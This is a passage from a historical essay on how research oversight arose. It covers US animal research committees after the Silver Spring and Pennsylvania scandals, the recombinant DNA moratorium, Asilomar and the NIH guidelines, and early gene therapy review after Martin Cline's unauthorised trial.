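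The 1966 act did not address whether an experiment justified the suffering it caused. Similarly, after the British organ scandal at Alder Hey, legislators dealt with the specific practice that had angered the public and left research review mostly alone.

### Committees with little power, 1971–1984

The institutional committee came from NIH. A timeline from ICARE lists 1950 rules for NIH's own laboratories, a 1971 policy on the care and treatment of laboratory animals, an expanded version for the whole Public Health Service in 1973, and a revision in 1979. The 1971 policy let institutions choose between accreditation and a committee to evaluate their animal facilities. From 1979, every institution that wanted Public Health Service money for animal research had to file a written assurance in which it promised, among other things, to have a committee.

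These committees mainly looked after buildings and husbandry. *Institutional and Self-Regulation of Animal Use*, a chapter in a 1986 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), cites an NIH estimate that only about 26 percent of them reviewed research protocols. The 1979 policy did not require a nonscientist or a member from outside the institution, and many committees consisted mostly of scientists who used animals themselves. In its two-page sample assurance, the government asked for a "commitment to comply", whereas the 1985 version made compliance mandatory.

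By 1983 NIH was under public pressure, and it tested the system that year by visiting 10 of the more than 800 institutions with assurances. It chose places without AAALAC accreditation and gave them at least a month's notice. The visitors saw no abuse and concluded that voluntary compliance was realistic, but they recommended defining the committees' duties more clearly and seriously considering outside members. Animal welfare groups objected that the sample was too small and included too few small institutions, and that the notice gave everyone time to fix problems. NIH visited five smaller institutions in 1984 and reached nearly the same conclusions, but found that their committees needed to do more oversight.

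A visit with a month's notice could show whether an institution was able to meet the standards, but not whether it normally did, so it was a weak test for cruelty.

### Silver Spring and the Pennsylvania tapes

The pressure had started with a laboratory in Silver Spring, Maryland. Edward Taub, a psychologist at the Institute for Behavioral Research, had cut sensory nerves in monkeys' limbs to study whether they could learn to use the limbs again. In the summer of 1981 Alex Pacheco, a founder of People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), volunteered there without revealing his purpose. He photographed filthy cages and monkeys with untreated wounds, and brought in sympathetic scientists at night to see the conditions. Police seized 17 monkeys that September.

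A judge convicted Taub on six counts of failing to provide adequate veterinary care. A jury reduced this to one count on appeal, and in 1983 Maryland's highest court overturned the remaining conviction because the state's cruelty law did not apply to federally funded research. Taub maintained that Pacheco had misrepresented the laboratory. The research later contributed to a treatment for people recovering from strokes. More important for the question of oversight, NIH ended the institute's funding because it had failed to keep its assurance, a promise to meet federal standards. NIH learned of this failure only after an activist had gone to the police.

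In May 1984 members of the Animal Liberation Front broke into a head-injury laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania and took about 60 hours of videotape that the researchers had made. The tapes showed a machine violently jerking baboons' heads to cause brain damage. Some of the baboons had apparently not been given enough anaesthetic, and staff joked about the injured animals. PETA edited the footage into a film under half an hour long and sent it to journalists and members of Congress. The researchers' defenders argued that the editing was misleading and that the work could help people with head injuries. After protesters occupied an NIH office in July 1985, the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, suspended the laboratory's funding.

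The tapes cannot have started the reforms of 1985, because NIH published its site-visit findings and a proposed new policy in early 1984, before the break-in. Silver Spring is more likely to have been the original trigger. A House subcommittee held hearings within weeks of the police raid, and *Institutional and Self-Regulation of Animal Use* suggests that NIH made its 1983 visits partly because of congressional and public pressure. The tapes probably made it harder for universities to resist the changes and easier for Congress to pass them.

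### The policy and laws of 1985

The Public Health Service issued its new policy in June 1985, after receiving 340 comments. Congress then passed three laws on laboratory animals, according to OTA. Two of them required committees. The Health Research Extension Act, signed in November, applied to institutions that received Public Health Service research money. Amendments to the Animal Welfare Act, signed in December as part of a farm bill, applied to registered research facilities regardless of funding, and to the government's own laboratories.

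| | Public Health Service policy | Health Research Extension Act | Animal Welfare Act amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | At least five, including a veterinarian, an animal researcher, a nonscientist and an outsider | At least three, including a veterinarian and an outsider | At least three, including a veterinarian and an outsider to represent the community's interest in the animals |
| Inspection | At least once a year | At least twice a year | At least twice a year |
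| Protocol review | Committee approves, requires changes or withholds approval | Committee reviews animals' care and treatment, with no stated power to approve protocols | Committee reviews painful practices during inspections, with no stated power to approve protocols |
| Power to suspend | Committee can suspend work that breaks the policy | NIH's director suspends or revokes the grant if problems continue after a warning | The federal agency funding the work suspends or revokes support if problems continue after a warning |

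An oversight body's two most important powers, to refuse an experiment in advance and to stop one in progress, therefore came from the funder's policy, not from either statute. In 1989, Department of Agriculture regulations under the Animal Welfare Act gave committees similar powers. Congress was cautious about interfering with science, and the *Health Research Extension Act of 1985* (Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare, 1985) includes a rule against prescribing research methods.

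The same NIH office supervised the review boards for human research, and experience with those boards could inform the policy. But animals, unlike human subjects, cannot refuse to take part in an experiment or complain about it afterwards. The outside member was meant to compensate for this in part, and was the most controversial addition. Some scientists feared that animal rights campaigners would use the position to delay projects or leak research ideas, while some campaigners refused to cooperate with the committees at all. The policy did not settle the matter, because a scientist from another university could serve as the outside member.

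The US committees are a clear case of layering. They began by checking facilities as an alternative to accreditation, became part of a compulsory assurance, and only later gained authority over experiments. All three dates used for the other oversight bodies come after a scandal. NIH's first policy for its grantees came five years after the stolen-pet stories, and the statutes came four years after Silver Spring. Some university may have had an animal committee before 1959, but that would be a local exception in a field that had long faced public accusations.

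### Canada and Sweden

Canada may be an exception at the national level. In 1963 its Medical Research Council asked for a study of how Canadian institutions were using laboratory animals. The resulting report recommended that every institution set up a local committee of peers and that a national council help these committees apply common principles. *Celebrating 50 Years of Animal Care*, from the Canadian Council on Animal Care (CCAC), says the report proposed placing the national council under the country's association of universities, with representatives of eleven organisations as founding members. The CCAC began work in 1968, three years before NIH offered American institutions the committee option.

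The study was under way before Pepper disappeared, so the American pet scandal cannot have prompted it, but the actual cause is less clear. Canadian humane societies were already campaigning about dogs that pounds sent to laboratories, and Canadian scientists would have known about the accusations against their American colleagues. Canada's system is proactive in the basic sense, at least within Canada, if the research council was only trying to improve standards in a growing field, but not if it was responding to complaints about particular laboratories. The council's correspondence from 1963 would be the best evidence, and without it Canada is only a possible case.

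Sweden is harder to classify. In 1979 it introduced regional ethics committees with equal numbers of researchers, laboratory staff and laypeople. This gave laypeople far more weight than the single outsider the United States required six years later, though the committees were only advisory at first. Sweden had also had an organised antivivisection movement since about 1900, when Lind af Hageby and Schartau founded a society there. The committees may therefore have been a political response to a long-running controversy, rather than a reaction to a sudden scandal or a result of scientists' foresight. We have no good evidence that a particular event triggered them, but this is weak support for calling them proactive.

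On the strictest reading, which also counts scandals in related fields, neither country qualifies. Norwich and Nuremberg had happened long before.

### Whether different committees reach the same verdict

*Institutional and Self-Regulation of Animal Use* predicted in 1986 that the American system might be inconsistent, because some committees would consider an experiment's scientific merit and others only the animals' care. The psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested the committees' consistency in *Reliability of Protocol Reviews for Animal Research* (*Science*, 2001). They recruited 50 committees, chosen at random from American universities and colleges, and each supplied three animal behaviour protocols it had recently reviewed. Plous and Herzog removed identifying details and sent each of the 150 protocols to a second committee. Nearly 500 committee members took part.

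The two committees reached different decisions on about four-fifths of the protocols. Their agreement was no better than chance, even for experiments that involved pain or the animal's death.

The study is open to reasonable objections. The second committee did not know the researcher or the facilities and could not ask questions, whereas real reviews often consist of negotiating the details. Many of the disagreements were not between approval and rejection, because committees can also request changes or more information. Behavioural research may be unusually hard to judge. Reviewers of grant applications and journal articles often disagree too, so the animal committees might be no worse than other peer reviewers.

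These points make the result less alarming, but low agreement still suggests that a researcher's chance of approval depends heavily on which committee reviews the proposal, and that approval by one committee is not strong evidence that an experiment is justified. The committees may still be useful, since two of them could each improve a protocol in different ways.

American oversight in 2026 still rests on the structure set up in 1985, and the Department of Agriculture and NIH supervise the committees under separate rules. The Animal Welfare Act excludes rats, mice and birds bred for research, while the Public Health Service policy covers all vertebrates, as *Facilitating collaborative animal research* explains. A privately funded laboratory that uses only mice may therefore have no federal duty to maintain a committee. The department added standards for birds in 2023, but these do not apply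 to birds bred for research, according to Merck Veterinary Manual's *Regulatory Requirements Regarding Use of Laboratory Animals*. Congressional Research Service's *Animal Use in Federal Biomedical Research* noted in 2021 that nobody publishes a central count of the animals used in federally funded research. The larger recent change has been in funding, with NIH announcing a programme in April 2025 to reduce its reliance on animal experiments and develop alternatives. That could leave the committees with fewer protocols to review, but it does not change their powers.

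## Recombinant DNA: rules before any known harm, 1971–1982

Committees on animal experiments gained their powers after activists had exposed particular laboratories, but in recombinant DNA research the scientists themselves raised the alarm. In July 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, and asked NIH to set up a committee. NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) within three months and in 1976 issued detailed safety rules that also required local committees. Nobody was known to have fallen ill because of the technique, and there had been no scandal about it. But biologists knew of fatal laboratory infections and a contaminated vaccine, and they had their own reasons for wanting to write the rules before anyone else did.

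### Tumour-virus genes and gut bacteria

In a recombinant DNA experiment, a researcher cuts DNA from two different organisms with restriction enzymes, which leave ends that fit together, and joins a piece of each. One piece is the vector, usually a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy separately from their chromosomes). The vector carries the foreign gene into a host cell, and the host's descendants inherit it. The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) reported that scientists had already put genes from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. This let them make large amounts of a single gene to study, and they hoped bacteria would eventually produce medicines such as human insulin.

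Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was interested in SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 his graduate student Janet Mertz was preparing to copy its genes in E. coli. That June, she explained the plan during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could escape from the laboratory and spread through people's intestines. He telephoned Berg on June 28 to object, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

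Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz, who was already uneasy about genetic engineering, told him she would not continue. Berg consulted other scientists, including virologists at NIH who worked in a building dedicated to colleagues killed by infections caught in their research. By the end of the year he had suspended the plan. His laboratory joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid in a test tube, but nobody there put the hybrid into living cells.

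SV40 had already reached millions of people. Manufacturers grew the virus for early polio vaccines in monkey kidney cells, and some batches contained SV40 as well. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, noted that there was still no sign that it had harmed them. Laboratory practice was also poor. Many molecular biologists had little training in handling germs, according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, and researchers handled viruses on open tables and sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. (Donald Fredrickson was NIH's director when it issued the 1976 rules, so he was describing a policy he had helped to make.)

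NIH had a small committee on such hazards before the RAC. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, had found hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus that could reproduce on their own. He was reluctant to share them unless the recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were several ways to force him to hand them over. Lewis sent the samples but kept pressing NIH for a policy. In 1972 NIH set up a Biohazards Committee, which approved his idea that recipients should sign an agreement. The committee had authority only over NIH's own laboratories, and several outside researchers who signed the agreement broke it.

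Berg organised a conference on tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, on the California coast. The roughly 100 scientists there found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people. One participant, Francis Black of Yale, said that five or ten deaths might be a small sacrifice for progress against cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research. Berg then had his staff tested for antibodies to SV40, and the tests showed that all of them had been exposed, though none was ill.

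### The call for a moratorium

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, of the University of California, San Francisco, spoke at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small meeting in New Hampshire. He and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics and copied the combined plasmid in E. coli. Their method was simple enough for many other laboratories to use. Two of the scientists present asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants who had not yet left voted to send a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. They also voted to publish the letter, which appeared in *Science* that September.

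The academy asked Berg to lead the study, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April 1974. By then John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with Boyer and Cohen to put frog DNA into E. coli, and the bacteria had begun to copy it into RNA. Yi considers this experiment the catalyst for the moratorium, because it suggested that bacteria could copy and use genes from almost any animal. Norton Zinder, a member of Berg's group, reportedly said that if they "had any guts at all" they would tell people not to do the experiments.

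The group made four requests in July 1974:

- Scientists everywhere should defer experiments that gave bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or that joined DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viral DNA.
- They should think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.
- NIH's director should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists should hold an international meeting early in 1975.

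NIH founded the RAC on October 7. This sequence supports the National Library of Medicine's view that biologists' concerns led to the committee. Public worry about genetic engineering went back to at least 1969, when Harvard scientists who had isolated a gene warned about its misuse on people. But the *New York Times* article on the frog experiment, published a few weeks before Berg's letter, focused on possible new medicines and did not mention biohazards.

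### Asilomar, February 1975

"Asilomar" usually refers to the international meeting. About 150 scientists attended, some 60 of them from outside the United States, along with 16 journalists who agreed not to file stories until it ended. Berg chose the participants. David Baltimore, an MIT virologist, opened the meeting on February 24 and told them that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

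The participants disagreed about almost everything. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate system for classifying experiments. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal epidemics, asked which of its members had experience with germs that cause epidemics, and few had much. Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium, now wanted to end it without the restrictions the group proposed. A group on animal viruses thought existing safety rules for tumour viruses would cover most of the work. Only Lewis dissented, and wanted researchers to wait for vectors that could not survive outside the laboratory. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, persuaded many participants that such weakened organisms were a promising safeguard. The virus group endorsed the idea the next day.

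On the last evening, lawyers spoke about regulation and liability. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, described how courts might treat an injury caused by the research and suggested that the US labour secretary might have authority over laboratory rules. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement. In the morning the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should resume with appropriate safeguards. When Berg called for a vote on the whole statement, Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing its final wording. Only four or five people voted against it, including Cohen, Watson and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

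The vote may overstate the agreement. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, reports a later claim, based on statements by Cohen and Boyer, that the atmosphere was so unpleasant that scientists were afraid to vote honestly. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote, which annoyed some participants.

The RAC, created nearly five months earlier, first met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

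### How the NIH Guidelines worked

The RAC spent the rest of 1975 writing permanent guidelines. Most of the critics who wrote to it about its July draft thought it too lax. A new subcommittee revised the draft, and in December the RAC compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Fredrickson held a public meeting in February 1976 and issued the guidelines on June 23. The National Institutes of Health (1976) announced that they applied immediately to its own laboratories, grantees and contractors. The guidelines set stricter conditions for research than the Asilomar recommendations, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*.

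The rules were meant to match the safeguards to the estimated danger, and they set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with open benches and standard good practice. P2 added limited access and special cabinets for work that produced a lot of airborne droplets. A P3 laboratory was separate from public areas and had an inward flow of air, and researchers did all work with open vessels inside cabinets. P4 was an isolated facility like those used for the most dangerous natural germs, with air locks, showers and treatment of waste and exhaust air.

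The guidelines combined these with biological containment, the use of organisms unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. EK1 systems used ordinary vectors in K-12, a standard laboratory strain of E. coli that does not usually settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the vector genetically and demonstrate the effect in laboratory tests. EK3 required further tests in animals or people, and by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval.

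Suppose a researcher wanted to study a chicken gene in E. coli. Singer's summary gives these requirements:

| Stage | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a mixture of fragments from all the chicken's DNA | P3 | EK2 |
| Inserting a single fragment that is at least 99 percent pure and free of harmful genes | P2, or P3 | EK2 with P2, or EK1 with P3 |
| Working with bacteria from the original mixture after thorough tests show that they carry no harmful genes | P2 | EK1 |

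The mixture needed the strictest conditions because it might contain unknown genes or hidden viruses. The same experiment with monkey DNA would in practice have required a P4 laboratory, since a monkey's genes and viruses seemed more likely to affect people. The guidelines banned some experiments, including the deliberate release of recombinant organisms and work with genes for very powerful toxins such as botulinum.

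Researchers estimated the hazard and proposed the containment in their grant applications. Their institutions had to have a biohazard committee, which could inspect the laboratory, certify that it met the requirements and advise on training. The NIH panels that judged scientific merit also checked the containment and could refer disputes to the RAC. NIH could end the funding of anyone who broke the rules.

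These biohazard committees later became the institutional biosafety committees (IBCs). At first they mainly checked facilities, as early animal committees did, and NIH judged each experiment. NIH had little experience on which to base the levels, and it acknowledged in its draft environmental statement that its confidence in the guidelines therefore depended essentially on scientists' judgement.

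Scientists also dominated the RAC. Of its 14 members in July 1976, eight had been at Asilomar, and only one, a professor of public affairs, clearly came from outside science and medicine. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the committee, warned at a public hearing that people might think its members had a vested interest in their own recommendations.

### Cambridge, Congress and the companies

The best-known local dispute was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. Some scientists there opposed it, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took up the issue in the summer of 1976, as NIH was issuing its guidelines. The city council temporarily banned the riskier work and appointed a review board made up mostly of nonscientists. The board heard evidence from both sides and decided the research could go ahead with some extra safeguards. In early 1977 the council passed an ordinance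 that applied to all such research in the city, whoever paid for it. Berg and others expressed the fear about the RAC that laypeople would not understand the science, and the outcome in Cambridge is some evidence against it.

Congress also came close to legislating. Four congressional committees held hearings in 1977 (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). Some bills would have banned the research pending a risk assessment, and others would have required licences for laboratories. One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. In 1980 Senator Adlai Stevenson proposed only requiring people outside NIH's rules to notify the government of their work, but Congress did not act on that either.

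Legislation may have failed for several reasons. Cohen and other scientists opposed it. Participants at a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the K-12 strain was very unlikely to become dangerous, which made a new law seem less urgent. Berg believes that the prospect of commercial products did most to end political interest in a ban.

Private companies using their own money therefore had no federal duty to follow the guidelines, although other government agencies had agreed to apply them to research they funded. Most companies chose to comply. Grace reports that they did so more rigorously than most universities because they had strong incentives and more money for safety. That is plausible but hard to check, since companies did not have to report what they were doing.

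The rules did not work perfectly at universities either. In 1977 a rumour spread that a Californian laboratory had broken them. UCSF investigated the rumour and learned that Axel Ullrich, a researcher in a laboratory trying to clone the insulin gene, had used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Ullrich had thought it was approved. The breach, which no inspector had found, seems to have been a mistake about paperwork and did no known harm.

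### How NIH relaxed the rules

NIH had expected to revise the guidelines as evidence came in, and nearly every revision made them looser. A new version in December 1978 reduced the restrictions and set up a procedure for further changes. NIH had to publish each proposal at least 30 days before the RAC discussed it in public, and the NIH director then decided on it. NIH also added 14 members to the committee that month, including six who were not biologists.

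In January 1980 NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, a strain of E. coli used in about 80 percent of studies. Many researchers now only had to notify their local biosafety committee instead of sending NIH the details of their work. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with K-12 almost entirely, after representatives of the local committees had asked it to reconsider the rules. Biosafety committees became more important relative to NIH while it was relaxing its rules, whereas animal committees gained power when the government tightened its policy.

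Baltimore and Allan Campbell wanted to go further and turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The RAC discussed their proposal in April 1981, and a working group rejected voluntary compliance. The group's chair, Susan Gottesman, offered an alternative that kept the rules compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and required prior review of certain experiments by NIH or a local committee. The RAC approved her alternative by 17 votes to 3 in February 1982, and NIH adopted it in April. By then many scientists thought the original fears had been exaggerated, but NIH kept the committees, and the RAC went on to review gene therapy.

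### Whether this was proactive

NIH created the RAC and the local biosafety committees before any scandal in recombinant DNA research, so they were proactive in the basic sense. They also came before any known harm from the technique. NIH wrote in September 1976 that it knew of no case in which recombinant DNA technology had created a hazardous agent. The earlier infections and the contaminated vaccine involved natural viruses. Those incidents made the new danger easier to imagine, but someone still had to connect them to recombinant DNA before an accident occurred.

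The RAC does not count as set up before a scandal on the strictest reading, which includes scandals in related fields, because it came after the Tuskegee story. However, Tuskegee probably had little to do with its creation. Pollack telephoned Berg more than a year before that story, and by the time it appeared Berg had suspended the experiment and begun planning a conference on hazards. Pollack drew a comparison with the atomic bomb. Mertz had taken a class at MIT with the biologist Ethan Signer, who worried that poor people would bear the risks of genetic manipulation as they had borne those of human experiments. Signer drew on a 1969 journal issue about research ethics, so that concern was also older than the Tuskegee revelations. Grace also mentions the influence of the Vietnam War and the environmental movement.

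Fear of legal liability came too late to explain the moratorium or the RAC. By most accounts, Dworkin's talk on liability frightened the scientists at Asilomar and made them more determined to agree on something the next morning. The talk is better evidence of why the meeting ended in consensus than of why it was held.

Many scientists wanted to keep outsiders from regulating them, and both participants and critics describe this as a large motive at Asilomar. But it led Lederberg to oppose detailed recommendations, because he feared they would turn into legislation. Congress held its first hearing on genetic engineering in this period in April 1975, after the conference, so in 1974 the scientists were anticipating regulation rather than responding to a bill.

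The researchers' own exposure seems more important than is usually recognized. In experiments on patients or animals, the subjects suffer most of the harm, but here laboratory workers would probably have been infected first, and the tests on Berg's staff showed how easily that could happen. At the 1973 conference Berg compared continuing without precautions to playing Russian roulette with researchers' own health and other people's. But self-interest did not make scientists consistently careful. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his own concerns if they had affected his work.

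NIH's control of funds mattered mainly after 1975. The moratorium had no penalties, yet as far as anyone knows every scientist observed it, perhaps because the field was small and its leaders were prominent. But a pause of several months is easier to sustain than years of expensive precautions, which NIH could enforce through its grants.

### Were the scientists right?

Grace did her study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, which wanted to know whether Asilomar deserved its reputation. She consulted historical sources and interviewed several scientists, including Berg and Baltimore. According to MIRI's summary, she found that the dangers that had prompted the conference turned out to be "effectively nonexistent".

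The precautions may still have been justified. Many of the scientists had thought a disaster was unlikely but would be very serious, and a harmless outcome is consistent with that view. Experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known at the time that the research was safe. Grace found no strong evidence that the world had come close to disaster, and no argument for safety that the scientists had clearly overlooked. She tentatively sides with the majority who thought the concern was worth acting on.

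It is also unclear how well the measures would have worked against a real danger. Scientists developed weakened bacteria, but these proved hardier than expected. Grace gives the example of an organism that escapes about once a month, and of precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would delay disaster by only about a month if a single escape could devastate civilisation. The guidelines could have moved experiments into stricter categories if the risk had looked greater. The ban on some experiments shows that the scientists would accept certain limits, but it is much more doubtful that they would have given up a large part of their field on uncertain evidence.

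The clearest benefit of the rules was better general laboratory safety. They forced many molecular biologists to learn how to handle microorganisms, which would have been worthwhile even if gene splicing had posed no special risk. But Baltimore thinks the attention to recombinant organisms probably drew concern away from the use of natural germs as weapons, which he considers the more serious threat.

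### The criticism that scientists kept control

Baltimore announced at the start of the 1975 conference that it would not discuss the genetic engineering of people or military uses of the technology. The organisers had considered inviting Signer but did not invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct the research. Science for the People, an activist group of scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely alone and that the public should take part. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

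Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, criticised this narrow agenda in 1982, and other scholars have since built on the argument. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) takes its title from Ben Hurlbut, a historian of science who argues that Asilomar became a bad model for making policy. In his view, the public should decide together what it wants from a technology, instead of leaving its direction to people who stand to profit from it. When experts define the problem as laboratory safety, everyone else can only react to their answer. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, have called for new global institutions to bring a wider range of views into such decisions.

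Berg and Baltimore reply that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Berg argues that it concentrated on plausible risks that technical experts could address. Both accept that the approach would not suit a subject such as stem cell research, where the main disagreements are moral. Berg also thinks the journalists' presence kept the conference from looking secretive, and that the scientists earned public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work.

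The reply is persuasive about the conference itself. The participants barely agreed on containment in three and a half days, and they probably could not have settled the future of human genetic engineering as well. The RAC also made the permanent guidelines stricter than the Asilomar statement, which counts against the suspicion that scientists only wanted to get back to work. But it did so after outsiders and other scientists had criticised its draft, and this suggests that wider participation improved the result.

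The critics have a stronger case about what happened with the excluded topics. In November 1974, while the moratorium was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity would derail the discussion of safety. At Asilomar, a former collaborator tried to ask Cohen about the patent application, but he refused to discuss it. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, two months before NIH issued its guidelines. Participants at a follow-up meeting in 2000, including many of the original organisers, agreed that the model was no longer appropriate, partly because commercial interests had made it harder for scientists to govern themselves credibly.

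## Gene therapy and embryo research: committees appointed in advance, 1978–2019

NIH wrote its recombinant DNA rules to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. By 1980 some doctors wanted to put altered DNA into patients, and others were creating human embryos in laboratory dishes. In both fields, people designed a review system before the work became routine. Planning for the American gene therapy system started shortly before a scandal broke, but the system was not ready until afterward. Britain's embryo authority is a clearer case of oversight without a scandal. Many of the researchers who supported it feared that Parliament would otherwise ban their work.

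### Martin Cline's experiment

Gene therapy inserts a working gene into a patient's cells to make up for a defective one. In May 1979 Martin Cline, a division head at the UCLA School of Medicine, asked the university's IRB to approve a trial in patients with inherited blood diseases. The plan also seemed to need approval from UCLA's biosafety committee, and Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that each committee at first deferred to the other. Cline avoided the biosafety committee by promising to cut up the DNA so that it no longer counted as recombinant. The IRB wanted advice from outside experts. Cline resisted because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas, and he was eventually allowed to exclude direct competitors from the panel. All four consultants still thought the experiment premature.

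In July 1980, before UCLA's IRB had ruled on his plan, Cline treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel and a 16-year-old girl in Italy who had thalassemia, a severe inherited anaemia. He took cells from each patient, mixed them with DNA, irradiated some of the patient's bone marrow to make room, and returned the cells. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The Israeli hospital's committee had asked UCLA and NIH whether the work came under the recombinant DNA guidelines, and approved it on the understanding that it did not. UCLA's IRB rejected the plan the day after Cline finished in Italy.

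After rumours reached NIH, an official telephoned Cline, who denied doing the experiments. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in October, and UCLA asked him to step down as division chief during its investigation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980). An NIH committee found in May 1981 that he had broken both the human subjects regulations and the recombinant DNA guidelines. NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant, required its own approval for his future work in either area, and arranged for reviewers of his grant applications to see the committee's report.

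Cline appealed, complaining that UCLA's IRB was slow, lacked expertise and did not keep proposals confidential. In *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982), the Departmental Appeals Board held that a faulty process would not excuse what he had done, and upheld the penalties. The committees had judged the experiment correctly but could not stop a researcher willing to go abroad and mislead his hosts. They did give NIH clear rules under which to punish him.

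### A study that began before the story broke

On June 20, 1980, three weeks before Cline's first treatment, the heads of national Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations wrote to President Jimmy Carter about genetic engineering. The Supreme Court had just allowed a patent on a living bacterium, and the religious leaders complained that no government body was adequately overseeing the field. The President's Commission, a federal bioethics panel, discussed the letter in July and decided in September to study the subject, according to its report *Splicing Life* (1982). NIH officials had heard the rumours about Cline by then, but there is no sign that the rumours influenced the decision.

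The report distinguished changes to somatic cells, which affect only the patient, from changes to germ-line cells (eggs, sperm and their precursors), which the patient's descendants could inherit. It compared somatic treatment to an organ transplant and called for especially close scrutiny of inheritable changes. It recommended creating a permanent oversight process "in anticipation" of problems, though it saw no immediate threat. The commission wanted the new body to be independent of NIH, which paid for much of the research. One of its suggestions was a national commission of 11 to 15 people, perhaps with a majority of nonscientists.

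NIH kept the job instead. The RAC, which it had founded in 1974 for laboratory research, agreed to take on gene therapy, and in 1984 NIH appointed a working group of 15. Four were laboratory scientists and three were clinicians, so the ethicists, lawyers and policy experts outnumbered them by one. Walters, Cook-Deegan and Adashi (2021), in *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*, report a sense of urgency at the first meeting that October, because of Cline's experiment and because several laboratories were preparing for trials. They add that the RAC's offer to review trials forestalled a new regulatory agency, which several congressional leaders wanted. (LeRoy Walters chaired the working group.)

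The gene therapy system does not count as proactive in the basic sense, because the press had exposed Cline's wrongdoing in the same field four years before the working group met. It does count as coming before known harm, since the President's Commission thought Cline's treatment had neither helped nor injured the patients. The scandal probably made NIH act faster, but the idea did not come from it. An earlier attempt in Germany had attracted little public attention. Researchers infected several sisters with a virus they hoped would supply a missing gene, but it did not work.

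### "Points to Consider" and the first approved trial

The working group's main product was "Points to Consider", a document NIH published in 1985. It listed more than a hundred questions, in seven areas, for researchers to answer, and the RAC would judge the answers case by case. Its clearest exclusion was that the RAC would not "at present" consider proposals for germ-line changes. Three members drafted that passage over lunch on April 1, 1985, and its substance stayed the same until 2019. Researchers with NIH funding had to follow the document, while privately funded researchers could volunteer for review.

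A proposal went first to the IRB and biosafety committee at the researcher's own institution, then to the gene therapy group, the full RAC and the NIH director. Cook-Deegan argues that this amounted to a national IRB and worked better than local review for such a prominent field. A university board may find it hard to refuse a colleague who brings in money and publicity, whereas a national committee can call on the best experts and works in public.

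The system's first human trial was meant only to track cells. The surgeon Steven Rosenberg wanted to put a marker gene into immune cells he was giving to cancer patients. He recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the NIH director refused to accept a split vote by the RAC in 1988. The researchers supplied more data, and the RAC approved the trial by 13 votes to none. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, calling the review inadequate, and the lawsuit delayed the trial for several months.

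The first approved treatment was for adenosine deaminase (ADA) deficiency, in which the lack of an enzyme leaves children with almost no immune defences. NIH researchers planned to remove a patient's white blood cells, add a working ADA gene and return them. The gene therapy group gave tentative approval in June 1990 with eight conditions, which NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (1990) list. Among other things, the researchers had to:

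- strengthen the consent form's warning about cancer
- stop the trial after two deaths related to the therapy
- specify which patients were eligible and how they would follow them up
- provide full data from related experiments in Milan.

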